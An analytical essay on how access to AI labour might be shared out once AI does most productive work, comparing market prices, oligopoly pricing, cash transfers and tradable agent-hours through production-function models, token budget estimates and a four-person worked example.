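# Allocating access to AI labour among people once it is the dominant productive input

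## What is being shared out, and why it stays scarce

AI labour is productive work that AI systems do on someone's behalf, such as drafting a contract, debugging a program or comparing treatments for an illness. The person or organisation a system works for is its principal. If AI systems come to do most of an economy's work, what people can get done will depend less on their own hours and skills than on how much AI labour they have. Some procedure, called an allocation rule, must then determine how much each person gets. Most of the possible rules are much older than computers, such as selling to whoever will pay, giving everyone an equal share, queueing, drawing lots, or leaving the decision to a committee or a vote.

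AI systems run on compute, meaning chips and the electricity that powers them. Compute physically limits AI labour because capacity used for one person's problem is unavailable for anyone else's. Providers meter and bill AI use in tokens, which are small pieces of text. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) puts a token at three to four characters of English. Tokens measure work poorly, since a large model may do more with a thousand of them than a small model can. The agent-hour, one hour of work by one capable AI agent, comes closer to what people want. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the heaviest one per cent of the company's own daily users of Codex, its coding agent, were regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026, spread over many agents in parallel.

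Counting agent-hours ignores differences in quality, so two people with equal hours have equal access only if their agents are equally good. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) splits access into availability (whether a person can use an agent at all), quality (how capable, fast and reliable it is) and quantity (how many a person can run). It argues that quantity sets agents apart from earlier technologies, because running many at once is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool. The gains from running more agents can flatten quickly when the agents are all alike, and people who are better at directing agents get more out of the same number.

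Access to AI labour also differs from income and from ownership of the machines. Income can buy AI labour, but a person may spend it all on other things, such as food and housing. Owning part of a data centre brings in money but doesn't in itself give the owner any agents to use. A student with a generous university account has access to AI labour but little income and no shares. A pensioner whose fund holds chip stocks may never have used an agent. A policy can therefore equalise one of the three while barely changing the others.

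### When AI is the dominant input

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday in mid-August 2026, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, so use was very uneven even among colleagues with unusually good access. But the work still needed people, because the agents did very little of the high-level planning, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

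Whether production can go on without people is what decides who earns the income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, set this out with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into total output:

$$Y = F(K, G(H, AI))$$

Here *Y* is output, *K* is physical capital (buildings, machines, robots and compute), *H* is human cognitive work and *AI* is AI software. The inner function *G* combines people and software into one cognitive input, *S*, which amounts to all the instructions that tell the machines what to do. The outer function *F* combines instructions with machines. As an example the paper gives both functions a standard form:

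$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\theta} + (1-\alpha) S^{\theta}\right)^{1/\theta}, \qquad S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta) AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

The exponent θ is negative, so machines and instructions are complements, and extra instructions soon add almost nothing without machines to carry them out. The exponent ω describes how people and software relate. They are also complements when ω is negative, but software can replace people entirely when ω is between zero and one.

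In the negative case, where AI is a tool in human hands, human work becomes the scarce input as software multiplies. Labour's share of income therefore settles at a positive level, capital receives the rest, and AI software's share falls to zero because software is so abundant. Growiec and colleagues reach the same limit when AI fully automates some essential tasks and leaves others to people. Workers move into the remaining tasks, which become the bottleneck, and their pay rises, although the software share may stay high for a long time before it falls.

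Once AI can replace people in every essential task, human work no longer limits output. Software can spread to whatever hardware exists, so hardware becomes the bottleneck. As *S* grows relative to *K*, the term in *S*, which has a negative exponent, shrinks to zero, and output approaches a fixed multiple of *K*. Physical capital's share of income then tends to one, and the shares of labour and AI software tend to zero. On this account, the lasting income goes more to the owners of compute, robots and other machines than to the owners of the models.

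This result holds only if software keeps growing faster than hardware. In the paper's baseline, capital and cognitive input grow at the same rate in the long run, and if they did so exactly, the formula would give capital a constant share below one. The limit of one therefore depends on the assumption that hardware will grow more slowly, which is plausible for chips and power stations. Wages could also hold steady or rise while labour's share shrinks toward zero, provided total output grows faster.

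Even with those conditions, the result matters a good deal for access. Wages spread purchasing power fairly widely because, as Growiec and colleagues put it, everyone has exactly one brain. Capital is far more concentrated. They cite American Gini indices of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, where zero is perfect equality and one means that a single person has everything. If wages fade as a source of income, a market in AI labour will increasingly divide it according to capital ownership, unless governments intervene. The paper compares taxes and transfers that might counter this.

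### Whether cheap AI ends the scarcity

AI is getting cheaper fast, and an obvious objection is that dividing it up will soon be as pointless as dividing up air. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of the small models behind some of the savings.

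Litowitz and colleagues have estimated how much AI labour would be available to each person. They start with a projection that AI in the United States will use up to 326 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028. At 0.0005 watt-hours per token, that is enough for 6.5 × 10¹⁷ tokens a year, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ a day. Divided equally among eight billion people, it comes to 225,000 tokens per person per day, or roughly 169,000 words, the length of a novel.

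Changing almost any step of this estimate could change the result. The 326 terawatt-hours is the top of a range that begins at 165, and using the low end would halve the budget. The estimate assumes that all the electricity goes to answering requests, but training new models takes 30 to 40 per cent of it; subtracting that leaves between 135,000 and 158,000 tokens. Measured energy use ranges from 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token depending on the size of the model, so the budget could be five times as large if the world ran only small models, or a quarter as large if it ran only the largest. Other assumptions lower the estimate. It divides American electricity among the whole world's population, leaves out data centres everywhere else and holds efficiency at its 2024 level. It also assumes that there will be enough chips to use the power. The estimate is perhaps accurate to within an order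 of magnitude.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives two ways to convert tokens into work. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, which comes to about 240,000 tokens. At that rate, the 2028 budget of 225,000 tokens per person per day gives everyone on Earth roughly one extra mind for one working day, every day. The second is based on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, which needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, the same budget provides between 14 minutes and two and a quarter hours of skilled work a day. Epoch AI stresses how uncertain both conversions are, and newer models will have different ones. Still, an hour or two a day is far less than the 60 agent-hours that OpenAI's heaviest users run, even allowing for the difference between an hour of an agent's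 running time and an hour's worth of human work.

Meanwhile, demand has grown. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that in mid-2024 the world used about 125 tokens per person per day, roughly a paragraph of text. By May 2026 Google alone was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, its chief executive reported (Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*), or about 13,000 per person per day. The hundredfold rise is rough, because some counts cover only the text that models write and others include what they read, but use clearly rose. Traffic from outside developers who build on Google's models grew from 19 billion tokens a minute in May to nearly 32 billion by October, according to Pichai's speech and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Litowitz and colleagues explain this growth with the Jevons effect, in which cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile and those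 uses use up the saving. The effect is named after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) defines an automated good as abundant only if total spending on it, price times quantity, falls towards zero. A low price alone does not meet this test. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, spending rises by half and the good takes up more of the economy's resources than before.

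Song then asks whether the owners of compute can go on collecting a scarcity rent, meaning income that they earn because others cannot do without their chips. The answer depends on how compute enters production. Suppose that it is one input among several:

$$X = A K_c^{\eta} Z^{1-\eta}$$

*X* is the output of AI services, *A* is productivity, *K*<sub>c</sub> is a fixed stock of compute, *Z* stands for the other resources used, and η is a number between zero and one. In a competitive market, the compute rent is then a fixed multiple, η/(1−η), of what producers spend on the other resources. If demand stays constant while productivity rises, producers need less and less of *Z* to meet it, so the rent shrinks toward zero even though the stock of compute hasn't changed. With η at one half, each doubling of productivity cuts the rent to a quarter of its previous level.

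Suppose instead that compute caps throughput, so that a given stock of chips can deliver only so much AI labour, however little everything else costs. The price then rises above production cost until demand fits under the cap, and the difference goes to whoever owns the compute. That rent survives even as production cost falls to zero, as long as people would use more than the cap allows. In Song's simulations, which use invented numbers, the rent falls from 64 to a few millionths when compute is an ordinary input, and rises from 446 to 607 under a cap. Under the cap, each extra percentage point of the compute that someone owns also adds about 0.3 points to their share of the economy's other scarce goods.

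Which of these describes the real economy depends on whether better software can keep making up for missing hardware, and on whether there is a limit to how much AI labour people want. Growiec and colleagues assume that software cannot keep making up for hardware, and their formula in effect caps throughput, because output ends up as a fixed multiple of physical capital. There is surely a limit to how much AI labour people want for simple questions. It is hard to see where the limit would be for research, medicine, litigation or running a business, and a model can keep working on one hard problem for as long as somebody will pay.

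Evidence on whether AI chips will stay scarce is mixed. In September 2026 Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, reported an indication from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, that production capacity could fall about $100 billion short of customers' needs in the following year. Nvidia sells chips, so it has an interest in reporting a shortage, and more recent news points the other way. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. In a newsletter of 30 November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put SpaceX's rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at about $11, down from $15.50. Shortages can therefore end, and compute rents may not keep rising. But even after this 29 per cent fall, anyone who can't pay $11 still can't rent the chips.

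Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which sells AI services, said in March 2026 that he expects people to buy intelligence "on a meter", like electricity or water (Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). If there is too little of it, he said, either the price rises and "it kind of goes to rich people", or society makes central planning decisions about its use, which he thinks almost always go badly. He wants to build enough capacity to avoid that choice.

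More supply would help under any allocation rule, and Altman may well be right that it would help more than a cleverer division of what exists. But so far it has not removed the need to decide who gets access. In the same conversation, he said that the cost of answering a given hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold in some 16 months, yet his company still wanted to get out of a world of "always being capacity constrained". He also expects customers one day to spend billions of dollars on a single valuable problem, which suggests that demand is not close to its limit. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns that if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents, AI could compound the advantages they already have. There are also alternatives to the two Altman gives, the rich or the planners. An equal ration or a lottery would give nothing extra to the rich, without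 requiring planners to judge anyone's project.

### Four people and 120 agent-hours

A small example lets us compare the results of such rules. Four people, A, B, C and D, share 120 agent-hours a week. They differ in income and in need weight, which measures how much a person gains from a given proportional increase in AI labour. D, who has a need weight of 4, might have an illness nobody has been able to diagnose, while A might be comfortable and want AI labour only out of mild curiosity.

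| Person | Weekly income | Need weight | Share of income spent on AI labour | Best division (hours) | Contribution to score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $800 | 1 | 10% | 15 | 2.7 |
| B | $100 | 1 | 10% | 15 | 2.7 |
| C | $50 | 2 | 20% | 30 | 6.8 |
| D | $50 | 4 | 40% | 60 | 16.4 |
| Total | $1,000 | 8 | | 120 | 28.6 |

When AI labour is for sale, each person spends a share of income on it equal to their need weight divided by ten. With preferences of this kind, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, the share stays the same at any price. If the price doubles, D still spends 40 per cent of income and gets half the hours.

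An allocation's score is the sum, over the four people, of each person's need weight times the natural logarithm of their hours. The logarithm gives hours diminishing returns: going from 10 hours to 20 is worth as much to a person as going from 20 to 40. Doubling A's hours adds 0.7 to the score, and doubling D's adds 2.8.

Giving a person one more hour raises the score by roughly their need weight divided by the hours they already have. If that number is higher for D than for A, moving an hour from A to D raises the score. The score is highest when the number is the same for everybody, which happens when hours are in proportion to need weights, at 15, 15, 30 and 60. An extra hour then adds about 0.067 whoever gets it, and the score is 28.6. Swapping A's hours with D's lowers the score to 24.4, even though the total is still 120 hours.

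The score excludes money and waiting time, so two rules that deliver the same hours get the same score even if D pays $20 under one and stands in line for a day under the other. Payments and waits therefore need a separate tally. The score also counts only each person's private gain from their own hours. That leaves out public goods, which benefit many people at once and are hard to withhold from those who did not pay, and positional uses, such as lawsuits, where one person's gain is mostly someone else's loss. Finally, the score falls without limit as anyone's hours approach zero, which overstates the harm if people can still get by on their own.

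Comparing need between people requires a value judgement, however much spending data is available. D's spending shows how D trades AI labour against everything else D could buy, but not whether a doubling of hours matters four times as much for D as for A. If A got ten times as much satisfaction from everything, including AI labour, A would still make the same choices. Anyone who thinks the four people's claims are equal, or that A has earned a larger one, would use different weights and get a different best division.

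The example also fixes the supply at 120 hours, so it leaves out Altman's answer. Giving everyone 10% more hours would raise the score by 0.76, so a rule that scores less than 0.76 below the best division could still end up with a higher score if it led to the extra capacity being built.

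## Selling AI labour at a market price

Suppose one company owns the 120 agent-hours and sells them every week. It doesn't know anyone's income or need weight, so it names a price, counts how many hours the four people ask for, and adjusts the price. A will spend $80 at any price, B and C $10 each, and D $20, a total of $120. At 50 cents an hour they ask for 240 hours, twice the supply. At $2 they ask for only 60, and half the hours go unsold. At $1 they ask for exactly 120. This is the market-clearing price, at which the hours people want to buy equal the hours for sale.

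| Person | Spending | Hours at $1 | Best division (hours) | Gain in score from one more hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $80 | 80 | 15 | 0.01 |
| B | $10 | 10 | 15 | 0.10 |
| C | $10 | 10 | 30 | 0.20 |
| D | $20 | 20 | 60 | 0.20 |
| Total | $120 | 120 | 120 | |

D needs AI labour most but gets a quarter as much as A and gives up four times as large a share of income. This division scores 23.3, compared with 28.6 for the best division.

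### How companies sell it now

Most sellers adjust prices less finely, posting a price per token and keeping it for weeks or months. According to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), at the end of July 2026 the company charged $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million tokens written for GPT-5.6 Luna, having just cut the price by 80 per cent. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same family, cost ten times as much.

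Consumers more often pay a flat monthly fee with a cap on use. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) describes running out of tokens on ChatGPT's $20 plan and being unable to get answers for several hours or even days. A $100 plan offers five times the allowance. Requests below the cap cost nothing extra, which works for people, who get tired, but badly for agents, which can send requests all night. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering the agent tool OpenClaw under its subscriptions and began billing those users by the token (Tangermann, 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*). The company said it had designed its subscriptions for other patterns of use and was managing limited capacity.

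Sellers also charge for speed and reserved capacity. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) argues that AI companies, like airlines and telecoms, sell a service with a delivery time, which a price per token leaves out. Amazon's cloud sells a "Priority Tier" with faster output, and Google and Microsoft sell "Provisioned Throughput", which customers reserve in advance. OpenAI's Fast mode runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 2.5 times the usual speed for twice the price. Batch services charge even less than the usual price but return results hours later.

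People often use AI that someone else pays for. Donner's *Is Compute the New Airtime?* lists six ways to get access: paying per token, subscribing, running an open model on one's own hardware, using an employer's or university's licence, using AI inside someone else's app, and using the free assistants that large platforms build into their products. In the last three, an institution, an app maker or a platform pays. A person's access therefore depends partly on where they work or study, as well as on what they earn.

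In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg, promises free versions for billions of people and a "dynamic auction mechanism" for anyone who wants to buy more compute. When demand surges, an auction raises the price, whereas a posted price leads to slow service and refusals like the ones O'Malley encountered.

### What prices do well

If B falls ill and B's need weight rises from 1 to 4, B spends $40 a week instead of $10. Total spending reaches $150, and the clearing price rises to $1.25. B's hours rise from 10 to 32, while A's fall to 64, C's to 8 and D's to 16. Nobody has to read B's medical records or compare B's case with D's. B also has no reason to exaggerate, because every extra hour costs B $1.25. A committee making the same adjustment would have to rely on information from people who gain by overstating their needs.

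At the clearing price, no two people would both want to trade further. A won't sell an hour for less than a dollar, and D won't pay more than a dollar for one. The first welfare theorem generalises this. If no single buyer or seller can move the price, people know what they are buying, and their purchases affect nobody else, then no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. The theorem holds however unequal incomes are. Moving an hour from A to D would raise the score by almost 0.19, but it would make A worse off, so the market division can be efficient in this sense and still score badly.

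Some effects of not charging users for AI were visible in companies in 2026. Fortune (2026) described "tokenmaxxing", in which employees run up their AI use because firms such as Meta and Amazon encourage it. Uber spent its whole annual AI budget in four months and then reportedly capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. A price discourages uses that are worth less to the buyer than they cost. Charging extra for speed likewise discourages people from requesting fast service when their work isn't urgent. This is a form of screening, which means inferring how much people want something from what they give up to get it. People with a deadline pay for the fast service, and others leave the busy hours free for them.

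Revenue from selling AI labour can also pay for more capacity. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, describes a cycle in which adoption brings in revenue and information about demand, and the company uses both to decide what to build. Suppose supplying another agent-hour costs 50 cents, counting chips, buildings and power. At a price of $1, anyone who adds capacity makes money, so competing sellers keep adding it until there are 240 hours and the price falls to 50 cents. Everyone's hours double, so D gets 40, and the score reaches 28.8, slightly above the score from the best possible division of the original 120 hours.

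That is a strong argument for prices if the extra capacity wouldn't appear under other rules. But a government could also build data centres, or buy hours from private ones and give them away, and the builders would be paid either way. Friar notes that companies must plan AI infrastructure years before they need it. Until the new capacity opens, a higher price mostly adds to the scarcity rent of whoever owns the compute.

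### Need and wealth in the same number

When A and D each pay $1 for an hour, A gives up 1/800 of a week's income and D gives up 1/50. Willingness to pay therefore depends on both how much people need AI labour and how much money they have, and the seller can't separate the two from the price alone.

An equal change in need affects everybody else far more when it happens to someone rich. If A falls ill instead of B, with the same rise in need weight from 1 to 4, A's spending goes from $80 to $320. The clearing price rises to $3 and A's hours rise to 107. D's hours fall from 20 to below 7, whereas D lost only four hours when B fell ill.

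Zuckerberg writes that the auction would ensure that capacity goes to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". A critical reply, also titled *The Future is for Everyone*, objects that auctions allocate resources to whoever pays the clearing price, so the wealthy will get more of anything scarce enough to auction. The objection is right about A and D. But the market works well between C and D, who both have $50 a week, because D has twice C's need weight and gets twice C's hours. The problem is therefore unequal incomes, and economists who like prices often want to change incomes before people buy and leave the price alone.

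The same problem arises when companies bid for AI labour. A drug company bids for agents according to what it expects patients or their insurers to pay, so it will bid more for research on a disease of rich people than on an equally bad disease of poor people. Measuring value by price also means that what A pays for a lawsuit against D counts as value, just as what D pays for a diagnosis does.

Metering may also change how poorer people use AI. Donner compares it with prepaid mobile data, whose users "dip and sip" while watching their balance. People who ration their use this way have less room to experiment, and experience matters. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10 per cent higher success rate in their conversations.

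### A model in which wealth sets the share

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, asks what people would do today if they expected their wealth to determine how much AI labour they get later. In the model, AI replaces all human labour at some unknown date. The total amount of labour stays fixed, but control of it passes from workers to households according to the capital they own on that date:

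$$l_i = \frac{(k_i/K)^{\lambda}}{\int_0^1 (k_j/K)^{\lambda}\,dj}$$

Here *l<sub>i</sub>* is household *i*'s AI labour, *k<sub>i</sub>* is its capital and *K* is the average. The denominator sums the same quantity over all households, so the shares add up to the fixed total. The parameter λ sets how strongly a household's wealth affects its share. If one household has four times the wealth of another, it gets the same AI labour when λ is 0, four times as much when λ is 1, and 16 times as much when λ is 2.

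A market in which everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on AI labour corresponds to λ = 1. D does better than that in the running example, where A has 16 times D's income but gets only four times D's hours because D spends a larger fraction of income. Maresca thinks that λ could well exceed one in reality, since the richest have more market power and are better placed to deploy AI. The formula does not specify the mechanism, which could be political as easily as commercial.

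Before the AI arrives, this rule gives every household a reason to save. Capital now pays its ordinary return and also improves the owner's position on the crucial date. Bonds don't improve it, so people will hold bonds only if the interest rate makes up the difference:

$$r_b\,\mathbb{E}[m] = \mathbb{E}[r_k\,m] + \frac{\lambda\,p\,V}{k}$$

The left side is the interest rate on bonds, *r<sub>b</sub>*, weighted by *m*, the value to the household of a little more consumption next year. 𝔼 is an average over whether the AI arrives by then. The first term on the right is the ordinary return on capital, *r<sub>k</sub>*, weighted the same way. The last term is the strategic premium, which is zero when λ is zero. It grows with λ, with the probability *p* that the AI arrives next year, and with *V*, the value to the household of everything its AI labour would then earn, discounted for the wait. It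 shrinks as the household's capital *k* grows, because an extra dollar then changes the household's share by less.

Maresca runs the model with two sets of beliefs about when such AI will arrive, one based on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, whose dates are more concentrated in the near term. These are the interest rates in the first year:

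| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Nearly all of the increase comes from moving λ from 0 to 1. Households also start out saving about 80 per cent of output, whereas without the competition they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be richer later. Since every household saves more, their shares don't change, and all of them would be better off if they could agree to save less.

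The savings figures are extreme, as Maresca says. The model assumes that every household believes the forecasts, and that productivity grows by 30 per cent a year once the AI arrives. It also gives all households the same starting wealth, so the four-to-one case never arises in the simulations, and they can't be used to judge whether the race would make inequality worse. My main doubt about applying the simulations to a market concerns the fixed date.

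If the market resells hours of AI labour every week, people can still buy them with money they save later, so they would presumably rush less to be rich by one particular day.

### Who uses AI and who pays for it

Half of American adults live in households with incomes of $100,000 or more. In a March and April 2026 survey by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, they made up 60 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users and 80 per cent of Claude's, but only 37 per cent of Meta AI's. The 24 per cent of adults in households with incomes below $50,000 made up 6 per cent of Claude's users and 32 per cent of Meta AI's. The Claude figures are based on 201 people, but the contrast fits Donner's point about platforms, since Meta puts its assistant in apps that people of all incomes already have.

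Census data also show AI use rising with income. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of adults in households earning $150,000 or more had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42 per cent in households earning under $25,000. Both numbers have probably risen since, because the Census Bureau published these figures in April 2026 but collected them in June 2025, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?*.

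Price can't explain most of that gap, because basic use is free and few people pay. *Not quite mAInstream* (Bowley and Wadford, 2026) found that only about 3 per cent of Bank of America's customer households paid for AI, with those above $125,000 and younger generations making up the largest share. In card data from Consumer Edge, the figure was 5 per cent for households above $150,000, where it had also risen fastest. However, the Bank of America Institute found that median spending grew most in February among households earning $75,000 to $125,000. Use also varies with education, and Bailey gives rates of 75 per cent among people with bachelor's degrees and 33 per cent among those who didn't finish high school. All these figures count users or dollars, so they provide little information about how many agent-hours each person gets, which is where a price would have the most effect.

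Differences between places are larger. Axios reports that people in Washington, D.C. use Claude at four times the rate expected for a city of its size. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* compares countries by ChatGPT visits per internet user, which adjusts for the smaller share of people online in poor countries. In May 2025, high-income countries had nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user as low-income ones.

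In spring 2026, 37 per cent of American companies with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with under 20 per cent of those with at most four, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Spending varies much more than use. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* reports July figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending: a median of $7,400 per employee in the top 1 per cent of firms, about $650 in the top 10 per cent, and $11.95 at the typical firm. A survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026) found a smaller gap. More than half of firms expected to spend at most $200 per employee over the year, and the top tenth at least $2,800. Some of the gap reflects need, since a software company has more use for agents than a restaurant does, but neither set of spending figures separates need from ability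 to pay.

### The token divide

Wheeler, in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, warns that falling prices alone won't close the gap in access to AI. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, illustrates what the gap could do with a hypothetical taqueria owner in Laredo, Texas, named Maria. Her landlord's lawyer uses AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer uses it to deny a claim, and a competitor uses it to undercut her prices, while her free chatbot stops after five exchanges. Frazier wants Congress to guarantee everyone a minimum number of tokens, which he notes an auction does not do.

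The usual reply is that Maria will soon be able to afford what her landlord's lawyer has today. In *tokens too cheap to meter*, the programmer jyn (2026) expects models as good as the current best to run on ordinary hardware within three to six years. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold each year. If that continues, a task that costs $100 now will cost between 10 and 80 cents in three years.

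But the price of the most capable model can move differently from the price of a fixed level of capability. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that token prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, but found no comparably fast fall in the top tier. *There's not enough AI*, a post on an investor's blog, reports that the price of Google's flagship model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. It also puts the price of the premium tier at 13 times that of the value tier, for a fifth more intelligence.

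How much Maria should worry about that last fifth depends on what she needs. The cheap model is good enough for translating a menu or understanding a lease, and there falling prices largely remove the objection. She gains less from them against a landlord who can also buy more and better AI each year. In the running example, A has four times D's hours at every price, so a lower price helps D a great deal with the illness but leaves D just as far behind A.

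### When a few sellers set the price

The efficiency argument assumed that no seller could move the price. The cloud companies Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute (Goodman 2026, *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*). *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant companies that build models.

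A seller gains from holding back capacity when buyers will pay more rather than use less. In the running example they spend $120 whatever the price, so a single seller would earn the same revenue from 12 hours as from 240 and would save the cost of supplying the rest. Real customers would at some point do the work themselves or turn to a free open model. With several sellers the incentive weakens. Suppose that an hour costs 50 cents to supply, and that each of *n* identical sellers chooses how much to offer while taking the others' amounts as given, a standard model called Cournot competition. The price is then

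$$p = 0.50 \times \frac{n}{n-1}$$

| Sellers | Price | Total hours | D's hours | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $1.00 | 120 | 20 | 23.3 |
| 3 | $0.75 | 160 | 27 | 25.6 |
| 10 | $0.56 | 216 | 36 | 28.0 |
| Very many | $0.50 | 240 | 40 | 28.8 |

Two sellers stop at the 120 hours of the running example, although buyers would pay enough to cover the cost of another 120. This weakens the claim that prices fund new capacity. They do, but a seller with market power builds less of it because each new hour lowers the price of all the hours it already sells.

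How far this applies to AI depends on how buyers respond to prices. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens from the model marketplace OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning that use changes little when prices do. Businesses with critical tasks keep paying, while hobbyists move to cheaper models. Inelastic demand for AI as a whole would give a monopolist great power, but it gives much less to a company whose customers can switch to a rival. OpenAI's 80 per cent price cut looks more like the behaviour of a company with rivals, at least in the cheaper part of the market.

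Model companies can also use their market power to decide who gets served and how well. They sell their own applications, so they compete with start-ups that depend on their models. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to bar them from unjustly discriminating against these competitors in price, speed or quality. A rule about price alone would still let a provider charge a rival the posted rate but answer its requests slowly.

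## Giving people cash, company shares or tradable AI hours

In the running example's market, D gets a quarter as many hours as A, despite needing them more, because D's income is lower. A government could still let market prices divide the hours, but give people money, shares in the companies that own the machines, or an equal number of agent-hours to use or sell.

### Cash

Suppose the government pools the four incomes, $1,000 in all, and pays everyone $250. A and B then spend $25 each on AI labour, C spends $50 and D spends $100. The price settles at $1.67 an hour, and the four buy 15, 15, 30 and 60 hours. This division has the highest possible score, 28.6, and the government can reach it without knowing anyone's need weight.

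The example favours cash because it measures need by the share of income people choose to spend on AI. Someone who has never used an agent, and doesn't know one could help with an undiagnosed illness, would spend too little at any income.

The price rises from $1 to $1.67, even though the supply is the same, because money has moved from A, who spends 10 cents of each extra dollar on AI labour, mostly to C and D, who spend 20 and 40 cents. The company that sells the hours takes in $80 a week more. Song proves more generally that moving money from one person to another raises the price of a good in fixed supply if the recipient would spend more of an extra dollar on it than the payer would. Until somebody builds more capacity, part of a cash transfer can therefore go to the owners of compute.

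Equal incomes would require a tax of 100 per cent, but a smaller transfer gets most of the benefit. If the government takes half of every income and shares the money equally, A has $525 a week, B $175, and C and D $150 each. They buy 39, 13, 23 and 45 hours respectively. This raises the score from the plain market's 23.3 to 27.7, more than four-fifths of the way to the best division's score.

The main weakness of these calculations is that they assume total income stays at $1,000 whatever the tax. Real taxes change how much people work and invest, and where they keep their capital. Suppose A moves the whole $800 abroad before the government pools incomes, and keeps buying AI labour from there. B, C and D can then share only their own $200, or about $67 each. A gets 76 hours, D gets 25, and the score is 24.2, so most of the gain is lost. Growiec and colleagues say that a basic income (a regular,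 unconditional payment to everyone) would probably need international coordination for this reason.

Some taxes are harder to escape. A land tax is one, because land can't move, but natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of all income, according to research that Growiec and colleagues cite. A tax on consumption would apply to A's spending at home wherever A keeps the capital, and at a constant rate it doesn't discourage saving. But it usually takes a larger share of income from the poor, who spend most of what they have. It would also miss a growing part of the economy if AI systems came to use much of what the economy produces.

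Growiec and colleagues call a basic income by itself neutral for inequality, because giving everyone the same sum leaves the dollar gaps between them unchanged. That understates its effect on access to AI labour. If each of the four people received $100 a week from an outside source, A's hours would fall from 80 to 54 and D's would rise from 20 to 36, because the market divides hours by relative incomes, which the payment brings closer together. But a fixed sum has less effect as other incomes grow. If A's own income then rose tenfold, A would buy 106 of the 120 hours. Growiec and colleagues therefore want the payment to rise with total capital income and to be funded by capital taxes.

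Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance a basic income, according to Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*. No country has adopted a basic income permanently. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally found better wellbeing and little effect on how much people work. But trials pay a small group with money raised elsewhere, so they can't answer the harder question of what effects the taxes would have.

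### Cash or the hours themselves

The textbook argument for giving people cash rather than AI hours compares two gifts of equal cost. Suppose an hour costs $1 and the government can give B either $30 or 30 hours that B may not sell. B could use the $30 to buy the same 30 hours, so cash can't leave B worse off. Here it leaves B better off, because B would buy only three extra hours and spend the other $27 on other things. Song makes the general argument that people given cash could afford everything they could have afforded with the gift in kind.

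Song lists three exceptions: effects on other people, paternalism and problems of commitment. *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an Epoch AI essay by Trammell and Ho (2026), gives a similar list, with economies of scale in place of commitment. Paternalism about AI labour need not be insulting, because people learn what agents can do by using them, and someone who takes the cash may never find out. Effects on others matter in court, where a judge may reach a better decision if both sides have had competent help. Economies of scale would favour providing hours directly if a government can buy them in bulk for less than individuals pay.

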